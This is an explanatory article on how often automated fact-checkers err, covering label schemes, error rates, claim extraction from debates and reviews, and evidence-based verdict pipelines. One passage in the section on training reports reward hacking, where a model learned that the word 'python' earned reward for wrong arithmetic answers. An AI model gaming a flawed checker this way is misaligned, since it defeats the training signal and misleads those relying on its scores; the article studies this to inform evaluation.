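# How often automated fact-checkers are wrong, and when their verdicts can be used as scores

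## What a fact-checker outputs and how it can be wrong

An automated fact-checker takes a factual claim, looks for evidence on it and gives a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted". The claim can come from a speech, a debate, a social media post or an AI system's answer. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually picks the verdict after reading a few passages found by a search. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, divides the work into four tasks: finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification for it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks made to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

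Suppose the sitting mayor says in a mayoral debate, "Crime in this city has fallen by a third since I took office." The checker extracts the sentence as a claim, fills in the city and the dates, and searches. It finds police statistics with 30,000 recorded offences in the year before the mayor took office and 20,000 last year. It also finds a news report that the police stopped recording small thefts halfway through the term, a change that accounts for perhaps half of the drop. It returns "supported" and cites the police statistics.

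Whether that verdict is an error depends on which labels the checker had to choose from.

### The label schemes

The smallest scheme has two labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test thirteen checkers, each of which reads a document and a statement and decides whether the statement is attributable to the document. The mayor's claim, for example, is attributable to the police statistics. This is a narrower question than whether the claim is true, since a document can be wrong or incomplete.

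A third label lets the checker abstain when it lacks the evidence to judge a claim. FEVER, one of the most widely studied fact-checking benchmarks, uses the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". A checker that had found neither the police statistics nor the news report should choose "not enough info".

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Its 4,568 claims are real ones taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations, and sources on real claims often legitimately disagree. The label covers such cases, as well as claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The mayor's claim is of the second kind, so a verdict of "supported", which counts as correct under two or three labels, is wrong under four.

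Professional fact-checkers often use a graded scale instead. PolitiFact, an American organisation, has six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". "Mostly true" means that a statement is accurate but needs clarification, while "half true" means that it is partially accurate but leaves out important details. Two careful people could easily disagree about which of these fits the mayor's statement. "Pants on fire" is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. Other organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain, publish an explanation without a rating.

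*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that there is no general agreement on how to categorise truthfulness, so anyone who combines fact-checks from several organisations has to convert their verdicts to a common scale. *FACTors* (2025), which presents a dataset of published fact-checks, mapped 68 verdict wordings onto six ratings by hand, covering 72,309 fact-checks from 33 organisations. For the rest, it used a trained model to predict the ratings and corrected the least confident predictions.

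### What goes missing in accept and reject

Counting right and wrong verdicts is much easier with two categories than with six. A "supported" label counts as an acceptance and any other label as a rejection, unless abstentions are counted separately.

The rejection category then holds both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which nobody found any evidence. Researchers routinely combine the two. Seo and colleagues merge "contradictory" into "not attributable" wherever a dataset has both, and *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) counts "unproven" and "mixture" as "false". This is a reasonable convenience when building a dataset, but using the merged label to score speakers marks them down for claims that were merely hard to look up.

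With a graded scale, somebody also has to choose which ratings count as true. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, used 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact had rated. If only "true" counts as true, 14% of these claims are true. Including "mostly true" raises the share to 33%, and including "half true" as well raises it to 53%.

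Merging three verdict labels into two can hide errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The system retrieved the right sentence, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it had no supporting passage. That answer is wrong under three labels, but if "refuted" and "not enough information" are merged, it counts as a correct rejection despite the two mistakes that produced it.

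### Two error rates and a truth share

Four quantities describe a two-way checker and the claims it works on:

- The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of false claims that the checker accepts.
- The false rejection rate, r, is the share of true claims that the checker rejects.
- Youden's index, J = 1 − a − r, sums up how well the checker separates true claims from false ones.
- The truth share, θ, is the proportion of claims in the set that are in fact true.

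The first three are properties of the checker, and the fourth is a property of the claims. In practice, a claim counts as "in fact true" if its reference label, usually assigned by a human, is "true". Machine-learning papers tend to use "false positive rate" for *a* and "false negative rate" for *r*.

J comes from the evaluation of medical tests. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as a coin toss or a checker that accepts everything (a = 1, r = 0). A negative J means that the verdicts would be more useful if they were reversed.

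If a checker with a = 20% and r = 10% checks 1,000 claims, 900 of which are true, it accepts 810 of the true claims and rejects 90. It accepts 20 of the 100 false claims and rejects 80. It is right on 810 + 80 = 890 claims, an accuracy of 89%. But 90 of the 170 claims it rejects, or 53%, are true, so a rejected claim is more likely to be true than false.

Accuracy hides this because it is an average of two different rates:

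accuracy = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)(1 − a)

The weights are the shares of true and false claims in the set, so when nine claims in ten are true, performance on true claims gets nine tenths of the weight. A program that accepted every claim without reading it would score 90% on this set, higher than the real checker, even though its J is 0 and the real checker's is 0.70.

This also happens in real evaluations. In the Labor Day study, two thirds of the hundred claims from AVeriTeC were labelled "refuted", so answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%. The actual system scored 65.0%. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on each label. The system scored 57.6% on that measure, and a constant answer would score 25%.

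With two labels, balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it should be the default for choosing between automated judges. One of their cases has 1,000 items, 8.3% of which violate a safety rule. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless items; the second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher J (0.61 to 0.49). J gives equal weight to a percentage point of a and a percentage point of r, so the second judge might still be the right choice where false alarms are especially harmful. That choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but accuracy implicitly weights the errors by whatever mix of violations and harmless items happens to be in the test set.

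Counting abstentions as rejections can make a checker look harsher on true claims than it is. Suppose the checker in the worked example also declines a random fifth of the claims, and each refusal counts as a rejection. Then a falls from 20% to 16%, r rises from 10% to 28%, and J drops to 0.56. (Declining a random share s of the claims multiplies J by 1 − s.) The difference between abstaining and rejecting matters when comparing models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave models of different sizes identical evidence on 300 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined far more often and were no more accurate when they gave a verdict.

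### How common falsehood is

The 53% in the worked example depends on both the checker and the set of claims. In the next table, a stays at 20% and r at 10%, and only the number of true claims among the 1,000 changes.

| True claims | Accepted | of these, false | Rejected | of these, true | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 830 | 20 (2%) | 170 | 90 (53%) | 89% |
| 500 | 550 | 100 (18%) | 450 | 50 (11%) | 85% |
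| 250 | 375 | 150 (40%) | 625 | 25 (4%) | 82.5% |

When few claims are false, a fact-checker's acceptances are trustworthy but its rejections are not, and the reverse holds when many are false. If more than about 89% of the claims given to this checker are true, most of the claims it rejects are true.

The share of true claims varies widely depending on where the claims come from. In AVeriTeC's test set, 25.5% of the claims are supported because, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain, journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, "true" and "mostly true" make up 11% of verdicts at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, another American fact-checking site. Sahitaj and colleagues found a higher share at PolitiFact, 33%, at least partly because they left out social media posts, most of which PolitiFact had rated as fake.

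Ordinary users ask about a different mix of claims. Wack and Warren collected posts on the platform X that users had asked Grok to verify, and among the 19,042 that got a clear answer, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. This is the accepted share of a fallible checker, so calculating θ from it requires knowing a and r. Wack and Warren also had a second model, from Perplexity, judge a sample of about 600 posts. Using its judgements as the reference gave a figure of 50.2%, which is reassuring unless the two models make the same mistakes.

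A debate transcript in which somebody checks every factual sentence probably has a higher truth share than any of these, since nobody has filtered out the dull true statements. A checker with the error rates above could therefore be wrong in only 4% of its rejections on a benchmark of dubious claims, but wrong in most of its rejections when checking a careful speaker. This assumes that a and r stay the same when the material changes, which they may not.

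### Three uses of a verdict

How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. It can inform a reader, be combined with many other verdicts into a score, or serve as a reward when training an AI model. The last two uses are already common for checkers of AI output, which Seo and colleagues note serve as both evaluators and reward models.

A reader sees one verdict at a time, often with the evidence attached, so what matters to them is how often a verdict of that kind is wrong. This is the 2% or the 53% in the first row of the table. A fairly high error rate can be acceptable if the errors are easy to spot. A "supported" on the mayor's claim does little harm if the news report about the recording change appears right under it. It is less clear that readers catch errors when the checker argues well. In their paper on model size, Pavlíček and colleagues summarise earlier experiments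 in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, while plain retrieved passages were a safer aid. An "unsure" answer also affected readers. Wrong rejections do harm too, because they teach people to doubt true claims. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles finding that people are already worse at recognising true news than false news.

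When verdicts are combined into a score, nobody rereads the evidence, but single errors matter less because opposite errors partly cancel. The share of claims that a checker accepts is a + Jθ. In the worked example, that is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.83, seven percentage points below the true 0.90, because 90 false rejections outnumber 20 false acceptances. This bias is tolerable if it is steady, because anyone who knows a and r can solve for θ. The score becomes misleading if the error rate is higher for one speaker than for another, because that difference would look like a difference in honesty.

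Checker errors matter most when the verdicts are used to train a model. The model produces answers, the checker marks them, and training makes answers with high marks more likely. If the errors are random, the damage is often modest. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, find that random errors shrink the training signal by the factor J and mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same factor and shows that it also sets the direction of the signal, so training favours wrong answers when J is negative.

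But an error rate measured before training covers only the answers the model gave before training. If the false claims that slip through have something in common, such as a phrase that sounds like a citation, training will make that phrase more frequent and a will rise, so a low starting rate gives little protection. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a flaw in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks meant that the word "python" could trigger a reward for a wrong answer. The model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

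## Extracting checkable claims from transcripts and arguments

In the examples so far, the checker already had a claim to work on. A recording of a debate or a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs must first be turned into single statements that evidence could support or contradict. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because the checker can then give a correct verdict on a claim that nobody made.

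Suppose the mayor's challenger replies in the same debate, in spring 2026: "They cut fifteen officers from the night shift last year, and that's why burglaries went up." By "they" she means the police department. The table shows her sentence going through five steps, with one possible error at each.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error | What the checker then judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
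| Speech recognition | "fifteen officers" | "fifty officers" | The police cut fifty night-shift officers in 2025: refuted |
| Assigning speakers | The challenger is speaking | The mayor is speaking | The right claim under the mayor's name: supported |
| Selection | Worth checking | Not worth checking | Nothing |
| Splitting | Separate claims about the night shift, the burglaries and the cause | "From the night shift" goes missing | The police cut fifteen officers in 2025: refuted, because the force as a whole grew |
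| Restoring context | "They" are the police and "last year" is 2025 | "Last year" is 2024 | The police cut fifteen night-shift officers in 2024: refuted |

Every verdict in the last column is right about the claim beside it. But three count against the challenger for something she did not say, and one gives the mayor credit for a statement the challenger made.

### From sound to sentences

Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a position paper on checking audio, cites a rate of about 2.5% for OpenAI's Whisper on clean audiobook recordings and a rate of about 18% for podcasts. The podcast figure comes from a 2020 corpus that predates Whisper, so current software probably does better. Even at 4%, about half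 of all sentences as long as the challenger's would contain a wrong word if the errors fell evenly. The word error rate also counts a harmless missing "the" the same as a wrong name or number, which changes the claim.

*LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) performs all five steps during a live broadcast. Whisper transcribes the audio while a second program identifies who is speaking. Every half second, this program compares the voices in the latest five seconds of sound with those from earlier in the broadcast. LiveFC then matches words to speakers by their timestamps. A language model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, and a smaller model then selects the sentences worth checking. Restoring context before selection helps with sentences such as "They cut fifteen of them", which hardly look like claims in isolation. Finally, the language model splits each selected claim into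 several questions for a search engine.

V and Setty report an F1 score of 0.90 for the selecting model on their own small test set, against 0.70 for GPT-4. (F1 combines the share of selected sentences that were worth checking with the share of sentences worth checking that the model selected.) They also ran LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024. It found 691 claims, including all 30 that PolitiFact had checked, and assigned 352 to Donald Trump and 339 to Joe Biden. On those 30, its verdicts matched PolitiFact's with an average F1 of 0.84. V and Setty give no error rate for transcription or for assigning speakers, so it is unclear how many of the 691 claims had the wrong words or the wrong speaker.

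Podcasts need the same first steps, without the time pressure. One dataset covers 531 episodes on news, politics and health in English, Norwegian and German, according to Chun and colleagues. Researchers transcribed the audio with Whisper and labelled the speakers with Pyannote. They kept a timestamp for every word, so a line that looks odd can be checked against the recording. About 2,000 utterances are annotated for whether they are worth checking and whether evidence supports or refutes them.

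The number of claims extracted from a transcript depends partly on which sentences are defined as worth checking. *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) presents MAD2, a set of 1,000 short synthetic conversations between two speakers. It counts 1,230 of the set's 8,192 sentences as worth checking, under a strict standard that requires a sentence to be verifiable, relevant to public debate and potentially harmful if false. The same team's position paper reports 3,368 claims for MAD2. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, and choosing between them would change the number of verdicts per speaker by a factor of nearly three.

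### Restoring context

MAD2 also offers some evidence that the surrounding conversation helps. A text model given only the claim separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.746, while one given the whole conversation reached 0.819. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) With the two sentences before the claim, the AUC was 0.779. Adding the two sentences after it made almost no difference, which is encouraging for live checking, where later sentences aren't available yet.

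However, these models did not look up evidence, and Chun and colleagues gave each claim the label of the political statement on which they had based the conversation. If a sceptical speaker correctly denied a false statement, the denial would be labelled false too. The gain may come partly from how the invented characters talk about false claims, so it is weak evidence that context helped the models understand what "they" or "last year" referred to.

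*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tests more directly whether missing context matters. Its method is to write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then search for evidence and reach a verdict on both versions. The missing context matters only if the verdicts differ. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare or AI, and the checker would reject a claim that was true in the context of the podcast. But "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no further explanation, since only one court fits.

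An extracted claim can receive the same verdict as the original sentence but on the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine an extractor that shortens a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions would be rated "supported", but the evidence for the shortened one would confuse a reader who checked it.

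Some sentences are too ambiguous to yield a checkable claim, such as "They will update the policy next year" when nothing nearby explains who "they" are. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, discards a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means, even if part of it is clear. It puts any content it infers in brackets, because inferences are less reliable than what the text states. Discarding ambiguous sentences avoids invented claims but misses some real ones, so habitually vague speakers have fewer of their claims checked.

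### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The best-known methods for splitting text come from research on long answers by language models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. The ChatGPT of the time averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a single verdict per sentence would have been too coarse. The score is the share of atomic facts that a chosen source supports. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58%, though that figure is now only of historical interest.

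FActScore keeps almost every fact it extracts. Human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the biography, but the published scores count such facts as unsupported. The method assumes that all facts have equal weight and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions, which fit biographies fairly well but not essays or advice. FActScore also leaves pronouns as they are, so it can produce "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying the person.

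In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed SAFE for checking answers on any subject. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE uses a search engine instead of a fixed source, which makes the evidence more current. It keeps FActScore's splitting instructions but adds steps to make vague references specific and to decide whether a claim is worth checking.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that these repairs were not enough. SAFE still extracted opinions ("I am 1000% better") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"), and its last step sometimes removed checkable claims. It also split statements too finely. It made four claims out of a statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, and the first was that Longwood House is a place. An answer can therefore get several easy acceptances for one doubtful statement, which is a bigger problem when acceptances are rewarded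 in training. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinions. It reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to as it extracts claims. The number of claims rightly varies with the material, with 0.03 per sentence in short stories and 2.3 in continuations of non-fiction books.

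Three human raters compared claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore because Song, Kim and Iyyer, to save time and money, left out SAFE's final step, which removes claims not worth checking. They also did not report how many claims either method missed.

VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the original method with GPT-5.

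### Premises, inferences and opinions

Splitting is harder with arguments, because much of their meaning lies in how the statements connect. Suppose both of the challenger's premises are true, so the police did cut fifteen night-shift officers in 2025 and burglaries did rise that year. But the whole rise happened before the cut took effect in November. Her conclusion that the cut caused the rise does not follow from the premises, and it is false. A checker that extracts only the premises would still accept both of the claims it checked.

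The extractor can avoid this by keeping the inference as a separate claim: "The cut in night-shift officers caused the 2025 rise in burglaries." Evidence can support or contradict that claim, though it is harder to find than a staffing figure. When Song, Kim and Iyyer asked people to judge claims from search results, people sometimes could not decide because nothing confirmed the connection between a claim's parts. Song, Kim and Iyyer also give an example of a claim that loses its point when split: that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

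Other inferences are logically invalid. Someone might argue that crime falls whenever the city hires officers, and that crime fell last year, so the city must have hired officers. Records could confirm both premises, but crime can fall for other reasons. Checking each premise separately will not reveal this mistake, so someone also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Arguments also contain statements that should not get an ordinary verdict:

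- "They'll cut another fifteen next year" is a prediction. Nobody can check the outcome yet, though a published budget might show whether the police plan such a cut.
- "This city deserves better" is a value judgement, which no evidence could settle.
- "I think some burglaries never got reported" is a hedged statement. A checker can look into under-reporting, but it has to keep the "some" and the "I think", or it will judge a bolder claim than the speaker made.

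LiveFC instructs its language model to remove redundant text and write more formally, which could easily remove hedges of this kind. Predictions and value judgements that are mistakenly selected for checking tend to be labelled "not enough evidence", which counts as a rejection when verdicts are reduced to supported or rejected. A speaker who talked mostly about the future would then look less truthful than one who talked about the past.

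### PremiseCheck

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies premise extraction to peer review, where reviewers sometimes misstate what a scientific paper contains. In one case, a reviewer complains that the results are hard to reproduce because the paper tests only Gopher, a model that does not seem to be public. But an appendix also gives results for a public model. The premise that the paper tests only Gopher is false, and the error is easier to spot once someone has written the premise out. Questions can hide premises too. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper does not test any.

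PremiseCheck has GPT-5.5 rewrite each comment as one to six explicit premises, without seeing the paper. A much cheaper model, Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, first separates premises about the paper from those that depend on general knowledge, because a true statement about the wider field would look false if Jev were asked whether the paper confirms it. Jev then reads the paper and estimates how likely each premise is to be true, using a question that fits the premise's type. The comment's score is the lowest of its premises' probabilities.

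The accompanying benchmark, ReviewFact, contains 9,267 comments on 217 papers in natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and the natural sciences. Its labels come from earlier expert judgements. A comment contains a factual error if it misreads the paper, overlooks something in it, misstates its content or makes a claim about it without basis. Only 4.8% of the NLP comments and 2.5% of the natural-science comments contain such errors.

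Song, Yan and colleagues compared PremiseCheck with GPT-5.5, which judged each whole comment against the paper. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistaken comment scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Field | Comments | Errors | AUC, PremiseCheck | AUC, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLP | 6,466 | 308 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| Machine learning | 216 | 46 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
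| Natural sciences | 2,585 | 65 | 0.675 | 0.678 |

PremiseCheck did about as well at roughly half the cost, but both systems perform closer to chance than to a perfect score. Of the 5% of NLP comments that PremiseCheck rates most suspicious, 10–14% contain errors. That is two to three times the rate in the whole set, but most flagged comments are still correct. Song, Yan and colleagues intend the flags as pointers for a human reader, and the flags are wrong too often to be used for much else.

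Three annotators traced a sample of the failures to their causes. Of 50 false alarms on NLP comments, 29 came from extraction errors, in which the extracted premise added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had written. Across the three fields, the most common cause was a claim the reviewer never made, which accounted for 21 of 85 false alarms.

Splitting a comment into premises also creates more chances for error, because rejecting any one premise means rejecting the whole comment. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true premises, and its errors are independent, it will reject 27% of comments with three true premises. Song, Yan and colleagues observed this effect when they replaced Jev with MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model that rejects many correct premises. Its AUC on NLP comments was 0.595 when it judged whole comments and 0.540 when it judged the extracted premises.

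PremiseCheck does not test whether a reviewer's conclusion follows, so it can miss an unreasonable demand from a reviewer who describes the paper accurately. When Song, Yan and colleagues counted errors of judgement as well as factual errors in the natural-science comments, PremiseCheck's AUC fell to 0.535, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 also did badly, at 0.578.

### Missed claims

The false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r* usually cover only the claims that the checker judged, so the extractor could miss half the claims in a speech without changing either rate. Suppose that a set of speeches contains 100 false claims and the extractor misses 25 of them. The checker accepts 15 of the remaining 75, which gives *a* = 20%. The extractor and checker together have caught 60 of the 100 false claims, although *a* alone would suggest 80.

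Missed claims distort a speaker's score if they are true more or less often than the rest. Suppose a speaker makes 90 true claims and 10 false ones, and the extractor misses five of the false ones. Even a perfect checker would then accept 90 of 95 claims, or about 95%, instead of 90%. Random misses would leave the score roughly unchanged, but misses probably aren't random, because vague or indirect claims are harder to extract and a speaker with something to hide has reason to be vague.

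VeriScore's recall term lowers the score of an answer that has fewer supported claims than is typical for its subject, so that a model cannot do well by writing one safe sentence. The term counts only extracted claims, so a claim the extractor misses affects the score as if the model had never made it.

To find missed claims, somebody has to read whole passages and mark every claim in them, preferably without seeing the extractor's list. The miss rate is the share of marked claims that have no counterpart on the list. Metropolitansky and Larson took a step toward this by having three annotators label 6,490 sentences from 396 chatbot answers according to whether they contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement improved with practice, from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

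Labels for whole sentences can still miss omitted claims. The challenger's sentence would count as covered even if the extractor kept the fifteen officers but dropped the burglaries and the "that's why". The human reader therefore has to mark individual claims, including the inferences.

LiveFC found all 30 of PolitiFact's claims, but this is a weaker test. A system that misses nearly 10% of claims could still find all 30 by chance. Journalists had also picked those claims for their importance, and a system may well find prominent claims more easily than passing remarks.

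ReviewFact can reveal missed claims because its labels apply to whole comments, regardless of which premises the extractor finds. The annotators examined 79 mistaken comments that PremiseCheck had scored fairly high. In 19 of them, the extractor had left out or weakened the mistaken claim. In two others, no single premise contained the error.

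## From evidence to a labelled verdict

Once the extractor produces a claim, the checker must find evidence and decide what it shows. Pavlíček and colleagues divide this work into retrieval, selection, judgement and validation. Their Labor Day claim went through all four stages, and the system wrongly labelled it "not enough information". Someone who saw only that label would probably assume the search had failed.

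Retrieval takes the claim and returns a ranked list of passages from a store of documents. The system in this study ranks passages once by the words they share with the claim and once by similarity of meaning, then merges the two rankings and keeps at most 40 passages. Retrieval fails if the store lacks the decisive passage, or if that passage is too different from the claim. For example, to confirm that the founder of the company Acme comes from France, the system may need to know that the founder's home town, Alder, is in France, but a passage on Alder's location mentions neither Acme nor its founder. The Labor Day claim was easier, and retrieval returned the right sentence.

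In the selection step, a small model compares each passage with the claim, and the best eight go to the judging model in a packet of at most 16,000 characters. This can exclude a passage that matters only in combination with another, such as the one about Alder. The packet did include the Labor Day sentence.

In the judgement stage, a language model reads the claim and the packet and fills in a form with fields for the verdict, the stance of each passage towards the claim (with a confidence), the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a written justification. The model can misread a passage, abstain unnecessarily, contradict itself or format its reply in a way the program cannot read. The Labor Day verdict went wrong at this stage, when the model entered "supported" even though it had marked the sentence as contradicting the claim.

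Finally, validation compares the verdict with the rest of the form. There are four rules, and a verdict that breaks one becomes "not enough information":

- "Supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage with the matching stance, at a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- "Supported" also needs evidence that covers the claim's assertions.
- "Conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict.
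- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

The first rule caught the Labor Day contradiction. But the rules can only replace a verdict with an abstention, so the final verdict was an abstention even though the model's reasoning contained the correct answer.

### What to record about each passage

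Finding the faulty stage afterwards is possible only if the checker has kept more than its final answer. A usable evidence label contains the passage, its source and date, its stance and the reason for that stance. For the mayor's claim that crime has fallen by a third, the labels might look like this:

| Passage | Source and date | Stance | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 recorded offences in the year before the mayor took office, 20,000 last year | Police statistics, January 2026 | Supports | The recorded fall is exactly a third |
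| Police stopped recording small thefts halfway through the term | Local newspaper, June 2024 | Contradicts in part | The change accounts for perhaps half of the drop |

The text and source let a reader confirm that the passage exists and means what the checker took it to mean. The date helps the reader spot old figures. The stance lets a program detect a verdict that conflicts with its own evidence, as in the Labor Day example. The reason shows the inference, here the estimate of "perhaps half", so that a reader can dispute it, but the stated reason may not be what determined the model's verdict. The checker should also save the verdict from before validation, so that a reader can tell whether the judge was cautious or a validation rule was too strict.

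### Errors with the evidence in hand

Pavlíček and colleagues kept all of this for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to trip up checkers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. A single model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged every claim under two conditions. In the first, the stores were tiny and held only evidence picked by human annotators. The two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, each had a store of about fifty passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of up to ten questions with the annotators' answers. Almost any search would succeed in such a store, so the remaining errors must come from later stages.

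The annotators had provided evidence for 228 of the claims, and the judge received complete evidence for 226 of them. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. Four of these errors were technical failures, and two occurred after the selection step dropped a passage. In the other 56 cases, the judge had the complete evidence.

The most common error was abstaining unnecessarily. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and for 33 of these the evidence was complete. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to "not enough information".

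Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts had matched the reference label. The rule about reporting words, which is easy to trigger by accident, overturned seven of those ten. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states", about Nigeria, triggered it because the program parsed "states" as a verb. Five more of the 18 followed the Labor Day pattern, and computing the verdict from the passages' stances would have corrected all five.

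Across all 293 claims, the rules overturned 24 verdicts. Ten of these had been correct, five changed from wrong answers to correct abstentions, and nine were wrong both before and after. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. This tally is slightly unfair to the rules because it counts a confident wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad, and most readers would prefer the abstention. Still, the reporting-word rule looks like a defect, and it could not have been found from overall accuracy alone.

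In the 15 cases where the judge abstained, it seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction. The annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge did not. Its verdict is defensible, since a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge replied that this proved nothing about the event itself. In four others it did not take a further step, such as dividing one stated number by another. These finer categories are tentative because the AI model Claude proposed them and no independent person checked them. The split into 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

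Several models show this pattern. In a separate test, ten judges from eight model families read identical packets, and all ten abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". Abstentions ranged from 17, for the 9-billion-parameter model, to 82. For seven of the ten judges, validation removed more correct verdicts than it added. Some of the abstentions may have been justified, since nobody had checked whether the packets contained complete evidence.

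### The same claims against full collections

In the second condition, the system searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. For AVeriTeC, it instead searched passages from archived web pages, averaging about 550,000 per claim. The model and packet size stayed the same.

| Dataset | Accuracy, small stores | Accuracy, full collections | Complete evidence reached the judge, small stores | Complete evidence reached the judge, full collections |
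| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly the whole loss came from the 65 labelled "not enough info", where correct answers dropped from 49 to 14. In both conditions, the system was right on 101 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had annotated evidence, so failure to find the evidence does not explain the drop well. For most of the "not enough info" claims, the small stores had contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. Wikipedia nearly always has something on the subject, and the model then tended to answer "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not examine whether some of these verdicts were justified.

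On AVeriTeC, missing evidence is a more likely cause. Only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages had every cited page in their collection, and all of the cited pages reached the judge for only six. (The AVeriTeC counts for the two conditions are not comparable, because one is of annotators' answers and the other is of whole pages.) The small stores had also inflated accuracy, because the annotators wrote their answers with the verdict in mind. Some of the 29-point drop therefore probably reflects the change from tidy answers to raw web text. Even among the 39 claims with all their pages available, the number judged correctly fell from 26 to 13.

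More elaborate search did not recover the loss. In one version, the model could trigger another search if the evidence seemed insufficient. In a second, it wrote up to three questions and searched for each. In a third, it worked as an agent that chose what to search for and which passages to read, which took eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. Compared with a single search, the agent scored four points higher on FEVER, five lower on FEVER 2.0 and six higher on AVeriTeC. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower.

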